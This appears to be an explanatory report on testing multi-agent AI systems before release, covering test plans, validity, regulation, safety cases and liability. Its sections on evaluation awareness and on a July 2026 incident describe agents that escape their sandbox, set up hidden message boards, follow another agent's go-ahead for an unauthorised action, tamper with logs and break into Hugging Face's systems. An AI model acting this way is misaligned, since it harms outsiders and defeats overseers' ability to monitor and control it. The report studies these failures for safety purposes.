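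A reviewer may also reject a bad recommendation without understanding what went wrong. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest giving reviewers a completed case and asking them to reconstruct what each agent did, what evidence it used and where someone could have stepped in. In the 2025 guide's supply chain example, a forecasting agent misreads one figure, and three other agents use it to order materials, schedule production and book transport. The test measures how long a manager takes to trace the bad plans back to that figure.

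These tests take time from the staff who are probably busiest. If reviewers miss too many planted errors, the project should stop until they have fewer cases, better tools or a simpler task.

### The silent run and the pilot

A silent run, or shadow mode, shows how the system handles the current mix of cases without exposing customers to its mistakes. The organisation pays for the work twice, and someone has to settle each disagreement between the system and the staff, because the staff may be wrong.

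Tuan and Sanyal describe such a run at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent compared new customers with a United Nations sanctions list. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese letters. They write that their simulation gate, a check that blocks unsafe releases, then found the faulty rule. Elsewhere in the paper they call the gate a proposed design, so it is unclear what was running at the bank. The case still shows why a few weeks of real names can be more useful for testing than many invented ones.

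A silent run can't show how staff respond to the system's advice or what its actions would change. For that, the organisation needs a pilot with a few real cases and a person who can halt the agents and reverse their actions. Pilots usually have more human supervision than the final system. Reid and colleagues warn that this can hide coordination problems until the extra supervision ends. It is safer to remove the extra supervision in steps and check the results after each one.

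### A test plan for the food claim

Suppose the insurer wants to use its four agents for claims of up to 500 dollars, with a handler reviewing every recommendation. An invented plan could look like this:

| Stage | Cases and runs | Measures | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 40 invented claims that cover every listed hazard, 10 runs each | Wrong recommendations, endless loops, forbidden actions | Any agent takes a forbidden action, or any run fails to end |
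| Fault tests in the sandbox | 60 past claims, each run twice without a fault and once with each of eight faults | Containment, time to detection, recovery | Any fault leads to a wrong decision without a warning |
| Past claims with handlers | 3,000 valid claims run once each, plus 60 with planted errors, shared among five handlers over ten working days | Valid claims rejected after review; planted errors caught | Handlers reject one valid claim or catch fewer than 54 planted errors |
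| Silent run | All new claims for eight weeks | Disagreements with handlers, settled by two senior colleagues | A wrong recommendation has a cause that is missing from the hazard list |
| Pilot | 300 claims of up to 250 dollars, with a pause after the first 50 | Wrong decisions, complaints, time taken to correct errors | One wrong rejection, wrong payment or data leak reaches a customer |

Stopping means finding the cause, repairing it and repeating every test that the repair could affect.

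The fault tests take 600 runs. The two runs without a fault show how much the results vary by chance. If a fault causes no bad outcomes in 60 claims, the true rate of bad outcomes under that fault is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. A fault that affects one claim in 1,000 would then cause at most about one bad outcome in 20,000 claims. But a fault that affects one claim in ten could cause one bad outcome in 200 claims, so the insurer would need many more runs to test common faults.

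Each handler reviews about 61 claims a day, of which one or two contain a planted error. Catching 54 of the 60 planted errors is a detection rate of 90%, although the true rate could be as low as 81%. The ten days take up 50 days of handlers' time, and other staff still have to check 3,000 decisions, so people's time may well cost more than the computing. The pilot is meant to show whether anything happens with real customers that didn't happen in the sandbox. It is too small to confirm a failure rate of one in 1,000.

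### Choosing what to cover

Nobody can test every state of a system with many agents. If each agent can be working, late or faulty, four agents have 81 combinations (3⁴) and ten have 59,049 (3¹⁰). At 60 runs per combination, testing them all would take about 4,900 runs for four agents and 3.5 million for ten.

Testers can reduce the number of combinations by testing pairs. Nine well-chosen combinations cover every pair of conditions for any two of the four agents. This misses failures that need three things to go wrong together, so testers should add the combinations that the hazard analysis marks as most harmful.

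Testers can also choose faults by how often they occur. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix of faults on 57,240 discussions of problems and proposed changes in 1,774 open-source projects that connect agents to tools. These discussions probably underrepresent silent faults, because people are less likely to notice and report them.

A third approach keeps searching for behaviour that no test has reached yet. FLARE uses a language model to read a system's source code and list what each agent should do and in what order agents can interact. It then varies the inputs and settings, favouring changes that lead to new behaviour. On 16 open-source systems, it covered 96.9% of the listed interactions, compared with 87.4% for the alternatives, and found 56 previously unknown failures. The 96.9% doesn't account for any interactions missing from the language model's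 list. FLARE also alters the agents' definitions, so some of the failures may not occur in the version a developer would release.

MASEval supports a method that estimates a system's overall benchmark score to within about two percentage points from 1% of the tasks. This saves money and is useful for comparing, say, ten early designs, but it can't replace a safety test, because the only dangerous failure could be in the other 99% of tasks.

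### Certification by simulation

Tuan and Sanyal propose turning test results into a certificate that software can check before it releases an agent. Their method starts from an ontology, a formal description of an industry's terms, roles and rules. A language model uses it to write test scenarios, the agent works through them, and another model call grades the answers. An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios gets approval, one that passes 80% to 95% needs a person's permission, and a lower pass rate blocks the release. The certificate applies to one version of the agent and expires when the code, the model or the ontology changes.

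Linking each certificate to a version is a sound idea, but the tests are not yet thorough enough to support it. In a trial with 125 legal requirements from finance, insurance and healthcare, the generated scenarios covered 48.3%, while the proposal requires 95%. Scenarios built around invented user types covered 33.1%. Simply asking a model for scenarios covered about 41%, and the method's lead over this was not statistically significant. When the researchers planted 25 faults in agents, the method's scenarios exposed 40% of them, compared with 48% to 57% for the other methods, but these differences were not significant either. One of the two researchers founded the company that develops the platform, as the paper discloses.

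With a single pass mark, an agent can also be approved despite a dangerous weakness. If 4% of the scenarios concern sanctions, an agent could fail all of them and still pass with a score of 96%. The researchers describe both thresholds as illustrative, and no agent in their trial reached the higher one. They leave the certification of agent teams to future work.

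## How far do test results hold once the system is in use?

A test is valid if it measures what the testers claim it measures and if its result carries over to the setting where people will use the system. In their 2025 guide, Reid and colleagues separate several questions that an assessor can ask about validity:

- Content: do the test cases cover the situations that matter? Claims from a single summer contain no winter storms.
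- Construct: does the measure capture the right thing? A tester who counts messages of agreement to measure coordination would give a high score to four agents that agree on the wrong date.
- Criterion: do the scores predict real outcomes, such as the number of complaints that turn out to be justified?
- External: will behaviour in the test recur in real use?

Another question in the guide is what would happen if people acted on a wrong test result. An insurer that finds no wrong rejections in 3,000 past claims can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, but that bound accounts only for error due to chance. A larger sample wouldn't correct for differences between the test and real use.

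### How tests differ from real use

Testers simplify the environment to make a test affordable. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent can do well with a short list of tools and tidy inputs but struggle when the list is longer or the inputs are messy. More realistic tests only partly solve this, because a detailed simulation may resemble insurers in general and still be hard to match to a particular one.

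Short tests can end before slow failures appear. An agent's behaviour depends on the messages and notes it has accumulated, so it may act very differently after several rounds. Agents can also adapt to one another and to the people around them. Suppose the payout agent keeps notes on which of its summaries handlers send back with questions. After two months, it may have stopped mentioning doubtful dates because handlers most often sent back the summaries that mentioned them.

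Changes to the system also limit how long a test result stays valid. According to Reid and colleagues, a tester who rewords a prompt or adds a tool is effectively testing a different agent. The insurer knows when it changes its own prompts, but a model provider can change the model without announcing it or renaming the product, and the insurer may notice only when wrong rejections increase.

Agents from other organisations are even harder to allow for. Even an accurate stand-in for a repair firm's quoting agent goes out of date when the firm replaces the real agent, and the firm may not tell the insurer. The insurer's own payment limits apply however the new agent behaves.

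### Can models recognise a test?

A model may also behave differently in a test because it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. They used 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1.

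The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's other models. Question wording that worked well for one model could leave another close to guessing. Because the models were judging finished records in answer to a direct question, the scores don't measure how often a model considers the possibility of a test while working, or whether its behavior then changes.

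Some experiments suggest that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one in which researchers trained a model to do this. When they adjusted the model's internal activity, it behaved during a test as it did with real users. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites similar work in which such adjustments changed how often models complied with harmful requests. It also cites studies that link models saying they are being tested with more refusals and inflated safety scores.

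However, *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites a study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned a test in fewer than 5% of runs in every condition, and the difference in behaviour under study remained when those runs were excluded. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested whether models exploit loopholes, found that models extremely rarely said they were being tested. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so these low rates don't rule out an effect on behaviour.

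How often models mention being tested also varies greatly between models and tests. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developer's intentions) because the model mentioned being tested so often.

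Suppose the insurer finds no leaks of customer data in 3,000 test cases, but its agents recognise 80% of the cases as tests and never leak data in those. Only the other 600 cases show how the agents treat real customers, so the upper bound on the leak rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 200. The insurer also doesn't know which 600 these are. If the agents recognise every case, the clean result puts no upper bound on the leak rate for real customers.

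When a model recognizes that it is being tested, the results are probably most misleading for failures it can avoid by being more careful, such as sharing private details or exceeding its permissions. By contrast, an intake agent that can't read a handwritten date will probably misread it in a test too. Recognizing a test can also make the results look too bad, because a model may take risks in a simulation where its actions harm nobody.

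### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, agents have to use a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards used in its products. It relied instead on isolating the agents, which were not supposed to be able to reach the open internet or one another.

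Both barriers failed. The agents shared an internal service for installing software, and some found they could use it to leave messages for other agents. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
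| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to ExploitGym agents but advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents' activity puts the service out of action; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes testing, and agents create a new message board |
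| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the break-in |

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reports the scale of the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

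Impossible tasks were a major cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents had already found the hidden string by cheating, but they believed the scoring software would check how they had obtained it. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version did not check how agents obtained the string, so the attack could not have improved their scores. These agents knew they were in a test, which contributed to worse behaviour.

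### When separate agents turn out to be connected

If the agents in 1,200 test runs can communicate, the runs resemble one large trial with 1,200 agents, and a tester who treats them as separate trials will misread the results. A success may reflect the pooled work of hundreds of agents. METR judges that the group reached milestones a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Testing agents in isolation would therefore underestimate what such a group can do.

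Testing an agent alone may also not reliably predict how it behaves in a group. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated over an unauthorised action, then took it after another agent posted a go-ahead. Other agents recognised the activity as wrong and refused to take part. Tests should therefore measure how an agent responds to requests from other agents as well as from users.

METR found that the agents had also altered entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 records of agents' work. All the changes it noticed were small experiments, though it can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that no tampering attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. In either case, testers should keep a copy of the logs where agents can't reach it.

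METR's account also has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates, approved the investigation's questions, and could remove non-public information from the report. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found errors in the analysis and expects that others remain.

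The incident doesn't show how often OpenAI's released products would behave this way. In preliminary results from its own later experiments, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its products. Applying a failure rate from one set-up to another would therefore be misleading, in either direction.

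### Containing the test itself

Other developers' tests also reached real systems in 2026. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A test can therefore harm outsiders before anyone has decided to release the system, so testers need to plan for that harm as they would for a release.

OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident, but the agents found weaknesses that nobody knew about. The technical report therefore recommends several independent barriers. It also recommends repeated attempts to break them, because later changes to the environment can open new gaps. OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they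 can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved the monitoring, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would detect a new kind of misbehaviour.

For the food claim, containment would mean a sandbox that cannot send real payments or emails, even if an agent obtains a working password. The insurer should also name someone who can stop the test and give agents a way to report that a task is impossible.

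### Making results hold for longer

The case for longer runs and repeated tests has the most direct evidence. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed more reasoning. The first agents in METR's data started on the evening of 7 July, and some were exchanging messages by the next afternoon, but they didn't break into Hugging Face's servers until 11 July. A one-day test would have recorded the forbidden messages but not the attack. Longer runs also give agents more time to escape, so testers should strengthen containment before they extend a run.

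Tests must be repeated because a change can raise a system's average score and still make it worse at some tasks, as happened with the Qwen model on banking support. The insurer could run a fixed set of 300 claims after each of its own changes, and every week in case the provider has changed the model. If a change introduces a fault that affects one claim in 100, the set has a 95% chance of including at least one affected claim. For a fault that affects one in 1,000, the chance is only 26%, so a major change needs a larger test. Reid and colleagues also recommend rechecking any LLM judge against human judgements whenever the system changes.

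Real usage records can make tests more realistic, but the evidence for them is mixed. In one method, testers remove the end of a real conversation and have the model being tested write a new ending. Li and colleagues found that the earlier messages carry traces of the model that wrote them. Even when the researchers replaced up to nine messages, the original model accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the records seemed. Past insurance claims avoid part of this problem because customers wrote them, but they can't show how a customer would have answered a question that only the new system asks.

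The argument for widening the agents' authority gradually is strong, though it rests on reasoning rather than experiments. If the agents are at first limited to paying 50 dollars on each of 300 claims, they can overpay by at most 15,000 dollars in total, even if every earlier test result was wrong. Ordinary payment software has to enforce both the limit per claim and the limit on the number of claims.

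Monitoring after release can show whether the tests predicted real results if the insurer wrote down its predictions before release. Suppose it predicted at most one wrong rejection in 1,000 valid claims, then finds 12 wrong rejections in a random sample of 5,000 valid claims. If the prediction were right, a result this bad would occur only about 0.5% of the time, so the insurer should restrict the system and look for the assumption that failed. It should also make predictions about earlier steps, such as the share of claims with ambiguous dates and the share of errors that handlers catch, because changes in these can reveal a problem before many customers lose valid claims. Mirto and colleagues' survey showed that few researchers have studied how long test results stay valid, so there is little evidence on how well such comparisons work.

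Sharing information about incidents can reveal hazards that a developer's own tests missed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to establish what happened, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. METR acknowledges that critical reports may discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this concern influenced how it edited its own reports.

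No one has directly measured how many failures such sharing prevents, but the July incident shows what can happen without it, even inside one company. An OpenAI team had seen an agent use the message board in late May, yet the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the board was. They allowed testing to resume, and agents were communicating again about a day later.

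## Who requires evidence before deployment, and what must it show?

For many uses of a multi-agent system, no law yet requires anyone to test the assembled system before release. The European Union has the broadest such rules, but they don't apply until December 2027. Until then, an organisation's duties come mainly from data protection law, the laws of its own sector and its contracts. Regulators and standards bodies also publish guidance, which is usually voluntary.

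### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their use and contains no definition of an agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, conclude that agents meet every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. The main duties fall on the provider, which is the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Before releasing a high-risk system, a provider must:

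- identify and reduce the risks, and test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance (Article 9)
- design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, in proportion to its risks and autonomy (Article 14)
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

These duties apply to the system in its intended use, so a provider of a multi-agent system has to test the agents together. But the Act sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of runs, so two providers of similar systems could choose very different thresholds.

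The first of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them to the dates below.

| Use | Position under the AI Act | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | High-risk product | 2 August 2028 |
| Emergency patient triage | Listed as high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
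| Credit scoring; risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | Listed as high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Decisions on eligibility for public benefits | Listed as high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of power, water, traffic and critical digital networks | Listed as high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Helping judges research and apply the law | Listed as high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
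| Claims for spoiled food; share trading | Not listed | – |
| Military use | Outside the Act | – |

If the insurer in the food claim operated in the EU, it would therefore have no duty under these rules to test its four agents together. EU data protection law would still require it to show that it handles customers' data lawfully, fairly and transparently (*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, 2026).

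Systems in use before the starting date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A lender that released a team of credit-scoring agents in November 2027 could avoid the high-risk duties as long as it didn't significantly change the design. If it replaced the underlying model, it might have to argue over whether that was a significant change.

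Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing or examples promote those uses. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A lender therefore probably couldn't avoid the duties by splitting credit scoring into small tasks and calling each one harmless. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

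For most listed uses, providers assess their own systems, and no outside body has to approve the result. The technical standards that would give them a common method are late. Nannini and colleagues found that by January 2026 only one of the main draft standards, on quality management, had completed its public enquiry. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

### When several suppliers provide the agents

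Suppose a hospital buys a records agent from one company and a messaging agent from another, both built on a third company's model, and connects them to triage emergency patients. None of the three companies sold a triage system. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. So the hospital would have to produce the evidence for the whole system, including parts it can't inspect.

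The European Union's Omnibus strengthened such an organisation's position. Where compliance requires it, the original provider must now supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Companies that supply models, tools or other components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and help they will give. Breaches can lead to fines.

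Two exceptions weaken these rules. An original provider doesn't have to hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. Suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models don't need a written agreement. Many frameworks that connect agents are open-source, so a hospital using one would have to test for itself how it affects the results.

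*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, notes that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles suggest. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes an imbalance between model developers, who have more expertise and resources, and the organisations that build and use the systems, which know more about the setting. A hospital can test the system on its own patients' cases, but it may have to rely on the developer's account of how the model behaves elsewhere.

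### Models, devices and banks in the United States

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. New York's Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. An insurer that rents a model and connects four copies of it didn't train the model, so these duties generally don't apply to it. The developer's evidence is also of limited use to the insurer, because it mainly covers catastrophic risks such as help with weapons, rather than errors such as misread dates. The EU's separate duties for providers of general-purpose models have the same limitation.

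Medical device law can apply to a multi-agent system as a whole. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a device for its intended use, so a company that sells four agents as one device needs evidence about the complete product. If a hospital connects several products that the FDA cleared separately, those clearances don't show that the combination is safe. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from device regulation, but only if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A doctor may find that hard when the basis is a discussion among several agents.

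In its 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve advised banks to have models validated by people independent of the developers. It also advised them to consider the combined risk from models that depend on one another or share data and assumptions. That reasoning applies to agents built on one base model. But supervisors revise such guidance, so a bank has to check which version now applies and whether it covers language models.

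### Guidance and standards for agents

Reid and colleagues give the clearest advice on multi-agent systems, which is to test the system rather than its components. Their 2026 report, the first publication from the Australian AI Safety Institute, prescribes no particular controls and makes no policy recommendations. Among the guidance for single agents, it lists Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* and *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. An organisation can use both to prepare each agent, but still needs to test the whole system.

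In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for information on agent security, including how to manage agents' identities. In February, it launched an initiative on agent standards. Neither step created a test that developers must pass.

Other industries have had such tests for years. Tuan and Sanyal compare agents with aircraft software, for which the DO-178C standard defines five levels and requires the most thorough testing at the highest. Medical devices and cars have similar standards, and the one for cars includes fault injection. Tuan and Sanyal found no equivalent for business agents. In their view, existing frameworks specify what an organisation should verify but not how.

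| Instrument | Status | Evidence about the assembled system? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Law, from December 2027 | Yes |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Law, in force | No, about the model |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | State measures for frontier developers | No, about the developer and its models |
| Vietnam's AI law | Law since March 2026; financial firms must comply by September 2027 | It requires high-risk systems to conform, but leaves the test method open |
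| US medical device review | Law | Yes, if a company sells the agents as one device |
| SR 11-7 | Guidance for banks | Partly, through combined model risk |
| Singapore's framework | Guidance | Reid and colleagues class it as single-agent guidance |
| NIST's agent initiative | Standards work in progress | No required test so far |
| Australian report | Research report | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary international standard | No, about how an organisation manages AI |

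An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can therefore be genuine and still tell a buyer nothing about how often a particular team of agents fails.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. To build one, an organisation goes through five steps:

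1. State a claim that could turn out to be false, such as a maximum failure rate for one use over one period.
2. Set out the argument, which breaks the main claim into smaller ones and explains why they support it.
3. Attach evidence to each smaller claim, such as test results or an inspection of the code.
4. List the assumptions that the evidence depends on.
5. Record the doubts, meaning specific reasons why a claim might be false, and either answer each one or accept it openly.

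For the food claims, the main claim could be that over the next six months the system will wrongly reject at most one in 1,000 valid claims, or that the insurer will notice a higher rate and stop the system. This is an invented sketch of the argument:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer tested the system it will release | Records of every model version, prompt, tool and framework, and of the handlers who took part | Nothing has changed since | A model provider may update its model without notice |
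| The tested system wrongly rejects fewer than one in 1,000 valid claims | 3,000 different valid claims with no wrong rejection | The graders recognise every wrong rejection | Some claim files may lack the document that proves the claim |
| **The result will hold for the next six months (most likely to fail)** | An eight-week silent run with a similar mix of claims | Customers, agents and handlers will behave as they did in the tests | Customers' AI browsers may word claims differently; handlers may check less carefully |
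| Staff will notice a higher rate and stop the system | A weekly check of 300 valid claims; a practice shutdown | Checkers use the customers' original documents | A small increase may go unnoticed for weeks |

The claim about the next six months is the weakest because no test before release can cover that period. Weekly checks can reduce the risk. If the insurer thinks the claim has a 30% chance of being wrong, and that the checks would catch four out of five such cases in time, the chance of an unnoticed problem is 6%. The checks must be sensitive enough to do this. If wrong rejections rose to one in 200, a weekly sample of 300 valid insurance claims would have a 78% chance of containing at least one, but at one in 500 the chance would be only 45%.

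An insurer that relied on separate test reports from four suppliers would also have to assume that agents that are reliable on their own are reliable together. The failures in ChatDev and similar systems are good evidence against that assumption.

A safety case can also become paperwork written to defend a decision already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. An organisation can guard against this by asking someone with no stake in the release to look for reasons each claim in the safety case might be false.

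### Approving a system whose actions nobody can list

Conventional risk assessment starts with a full list of what a system will do. Assessors cannot write such a list for an agent, even if they know all of its tools. An agent with only four tools can call them in more than a million different sequences over ten steps (4¹⁰), and each call can contain different text.

Reid and colleagues suggest two ways to approve such systems. One is to approve each plan an agent produces instead of approving the agent once. This works for occasional large tasks, but thousands of claims that each needed a plan would soon overwhelm reviewers. The other is to treat the agent like an apprentice and give it more authority as evidence of good work builds up. Reid and colleagues point out that an AI system can't be sanctioned or held answerable as an employee can. Its record also loses much of its value when the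 provider replaces the model.

Tuan and Sanyal define four levels of autonomy that could structure such an apprenticeship. The agent only makes suggestions at the first level. It proposes a plan and waits for approval at the second. It acts within set limits and refers uncertain cases to a person at the third, and it acts alone and reports afterwards at the fourth. Their proposal requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each successive level.

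Nannini and colleagues add that limits must be enforced outside the model, because a model may evade oversight even when its instructions forbid this. They recommend requiring a person's approval before an irreversible action if the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable. During the wait, software could pause only the steps that depend on that action.

The system can also drift from what the assessor approved. The AI Act treats an unplanned change as a substantial modification if it affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. Choosing among documented tools isn't such a change if the provider foresaw and tested it. Changes are harder to classify when an agent gradually builds up memory and starts combining tools in new ways. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving dated copies of the agents' tools, memory and rules so the provider can tell a lasting change from ordinary random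 variation.

They also argue that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements" of the Act. Their reasoning is sound, since a provider that can't detect when a system leaves its tested limits can't show that the system stays within them. But the preprint appeared before the Omnibus, and the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, so the claim is better read as a warning about that date than as a description of a current ban.

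An assessor can approve a limit on harm, such as a payment limit, without predicting every action the system might take, provided that the harm can only happen through a step that software controls. No similar limit exists for misleading medical advice, because the words themselves cause the harm.

### Who is liable

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 no major jurisdiction had passed a law specifically on liability for agents' autonomous actions. Existing law on negligence, contracts and defective products is being stretched to cover these actions, with inconsistent results.

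The woman with the penicillin allergy could sue the hospital or doctor for negligence. If the scribe, records, prescribing and checking agents came from four companies, she might also have a claim against those suppliers in the EU under the revised Product Liability Directive. The directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. She wouldn't have to prove that a supplier was careless, only that the product was defective and caused her injury. Courts can presume these points when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If several companies are liable for the same injury, she can claim the full amount from any of them.

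The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. If the insurer wrongly rejected a customer's food claim, she would rely on her insurance contract instead. She wouldn't need to know which agent misread the date, because her contract is with the insurer.

The organisation that uses the agents may be liable even when a supplier made the mistake. In the Vietnamese sanctions case described by Tuan and Sanyal, the law made the bank, not the vendor, liable for a missed match. Such a bank can recover its loss from the vendor only if their contract allows it. Before release, the bank should therefore settle who keeps the logs, who must announce model changes, who can demand a joint test and who pays for which failures.

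Blame may also fall on the person who approved the final decision. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge" for failures they could not realistically prevent. A doctor who signs 200 prescriptions a day is a weak safeguard, and holding her solely responsible would give the hospital less reason to improve the agents.

### Should testing be mandatory?

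The argument for a legal duty to test is that a hospital or lender chooses the system and saves money from it, while patients and loan applicants are harmed by many of its errors and can't inspect it. Unless victims discover an error and can trace it to the system, liability gives the organisation no reason to test. For example, a benefits claimant who repays money she never owed may not discover the error or be able to trace it.

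Voluntary disclosure also looks weak. Nannini and colleagues cite an index of 30 agent products in which fewer than 20% of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. Some developers may have tested without publishing results, but buyers can't tell them apart from those that didn't test.

Opponents can object that the burden of testing falls hardest on small organisations. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, however many customers an organisation has. That is 3% of a year's claims for an insurer that handles 100,000 food claims a year, but three years' worth for one that handles 1,000. Small firms could pool their cases or buy a system that its supplier had tested as a whole, but each would still have to check its own handlers and mix of claims.

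Delaying deployment can also cause harm. If a system would prevent more serious errors than it caused, every month of extra testing would leave patients with the worse alternative. But this argument depends on evidence that the system is better, which a hospital can't get without testing, so it supports a quick, supervised trial more than an untested release.

False assurance is a more serious objection, because it applies even if testing is cheap. Nannini and colleagues argue that validated methods for evaluating drift in multi-agent systems don't yet exist. A law that required a certificate now could reward developers for passing weak tests, and buyers might then stop asking questions. The EU's experience gives this concern some support. In the Omnibus, its legislators cited late standards and unprepared national authorities as reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

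These objections are stronger against a compulsory exam with a single pass mark than against a duty to produce evidence. A law could require the provider to define failure, test the assembled system, report every run and state what the tests did not cover, while still allowing the test methods to improve. Independent reviewers could check the evidence where a failure might kill someone or cause irreversible losses. For a $250 food claim, a right to human review and a random check of rejected claims would probably protect customers at much lower cost.
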